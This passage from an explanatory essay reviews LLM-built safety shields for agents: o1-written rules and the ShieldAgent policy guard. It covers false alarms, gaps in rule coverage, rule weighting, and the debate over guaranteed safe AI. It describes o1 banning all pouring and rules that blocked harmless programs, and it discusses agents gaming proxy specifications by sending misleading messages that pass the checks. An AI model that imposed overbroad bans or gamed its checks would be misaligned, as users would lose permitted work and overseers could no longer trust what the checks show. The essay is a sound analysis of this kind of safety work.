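| Household robot | 100% | 95.56% |
| Autonomous car | 8 of 8 scenarios | 5 of 8 scenarios |

The hand-written rules for code also produced false alarms. By the paper's count, they flagged 333 programs, and human reviewers let 58 of these, about one in six, run because the programs were harmless. In four of the 25 risk categories, including system monitoring, every flagged program was harmless.

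The paper reports o1's results for the household robot inconsistently. It describes 95.56 per cent both as the share of risky cases stopped, which is *recall*, and as *precision*, the share of stopped cases that were really risky. But it gives recall as 70.96 per cent. If the labels are right, the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. If Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, the rules caught about 96 per cent of the hazards, but 29 per cent of the cases they stopped were harmless.

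Some of o1's rules were too narrow. When asked to protect critical configuration files, it tended to cover only the files named in its examples. Its rule for driving in fog or rain limited speed only in the fast lane. Another rule was too broad. Given the vague instruction to avoid unsafe results when pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

ShieldAgent, a system by Chen and colleagues, starts from written policies instead. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and translates them into temporal logic. It then rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. On the paper's benchmark, ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe runs and identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules.

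The results were weaker when ShieldAgent advised a web agent. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, the worst of the six environments, and from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on Maps, the best. Roughly a fifth to a half of the completed tasks still broke a policy. In this test, ShieldAgent gave feedback that the agent could use to adjust its behaviour, which is a much weaker intervention than a shield that controls every action.

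ShieldAgent also brings back the problem of choosing weights. Chen and colleagues found that some extracted rules might be inaccurate and that enforcing all of them absolutely could cause many false alarms. They therefore learn a weight $\theta_r$ for each rule $r$ from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The system gives each choice, acting or not acting, a probability proportional to

$$
\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}} \theta_r\Big),
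$$

and permits the action if its probability exceeds that of not acting by at least a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's record. One rule, with weight 1, forbids deleting records under audit. Another, with weight 2, requires deletion when the customer asks. If both apply, deleting the record has a probability of 0.73 and keeping it 0.27, so at a threshold of 0 the system permits the deletion. A weight that is too low can let the agent break an important rule, much as a penalty of 5 made collisions worthwhile.

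Neither evaluation measures how often rule-writers overlook a harm. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. Chen and colleagues created their unsafe examples by attacking an agent until it broke a policy they had already extracted. Newer models are far more capable than o1 and GPT-4o and probably make fewer translation errors. They might also suggest harms that the designers hadn't considered, but neither paper tested this.

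### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes a way to guarantee safety for AI systems in general. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. A shield's guarantee has similar components, but its model covers a much smaller world.

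The main objection is that many serious harms are hard to specify formally. Designers can define a collision by the positions of a robot and a person, but they have no comparable definition of manipulating a customer or provoking public unrest. To make a rule checkable, they have to replace such terms with something observable. A rule against misleading customers might become "every price in the message matches the database", but a message with correct prices can still mislead. The specification is then a proxy, like the reward, and an agent whose reward favours misleading people has an incentive to find misleading messages that pass the check.

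Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to cover every harm to be useful. A proof that a robot can't hit anyone is valuable even if nobody can define every other way to harm a person. Designers can start with harms they can define and leave unclear cases to people, as the rule for bank transfers does. They can also publish the specification so others can look for gaps, which is harder with values hidden in a neural network.

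This reply justifies guarantees against particular harms, but not a general claim that the system is safe. The specification is likely to leave out the harms that are hardest to define, and a wrong reward can favour those same harms.
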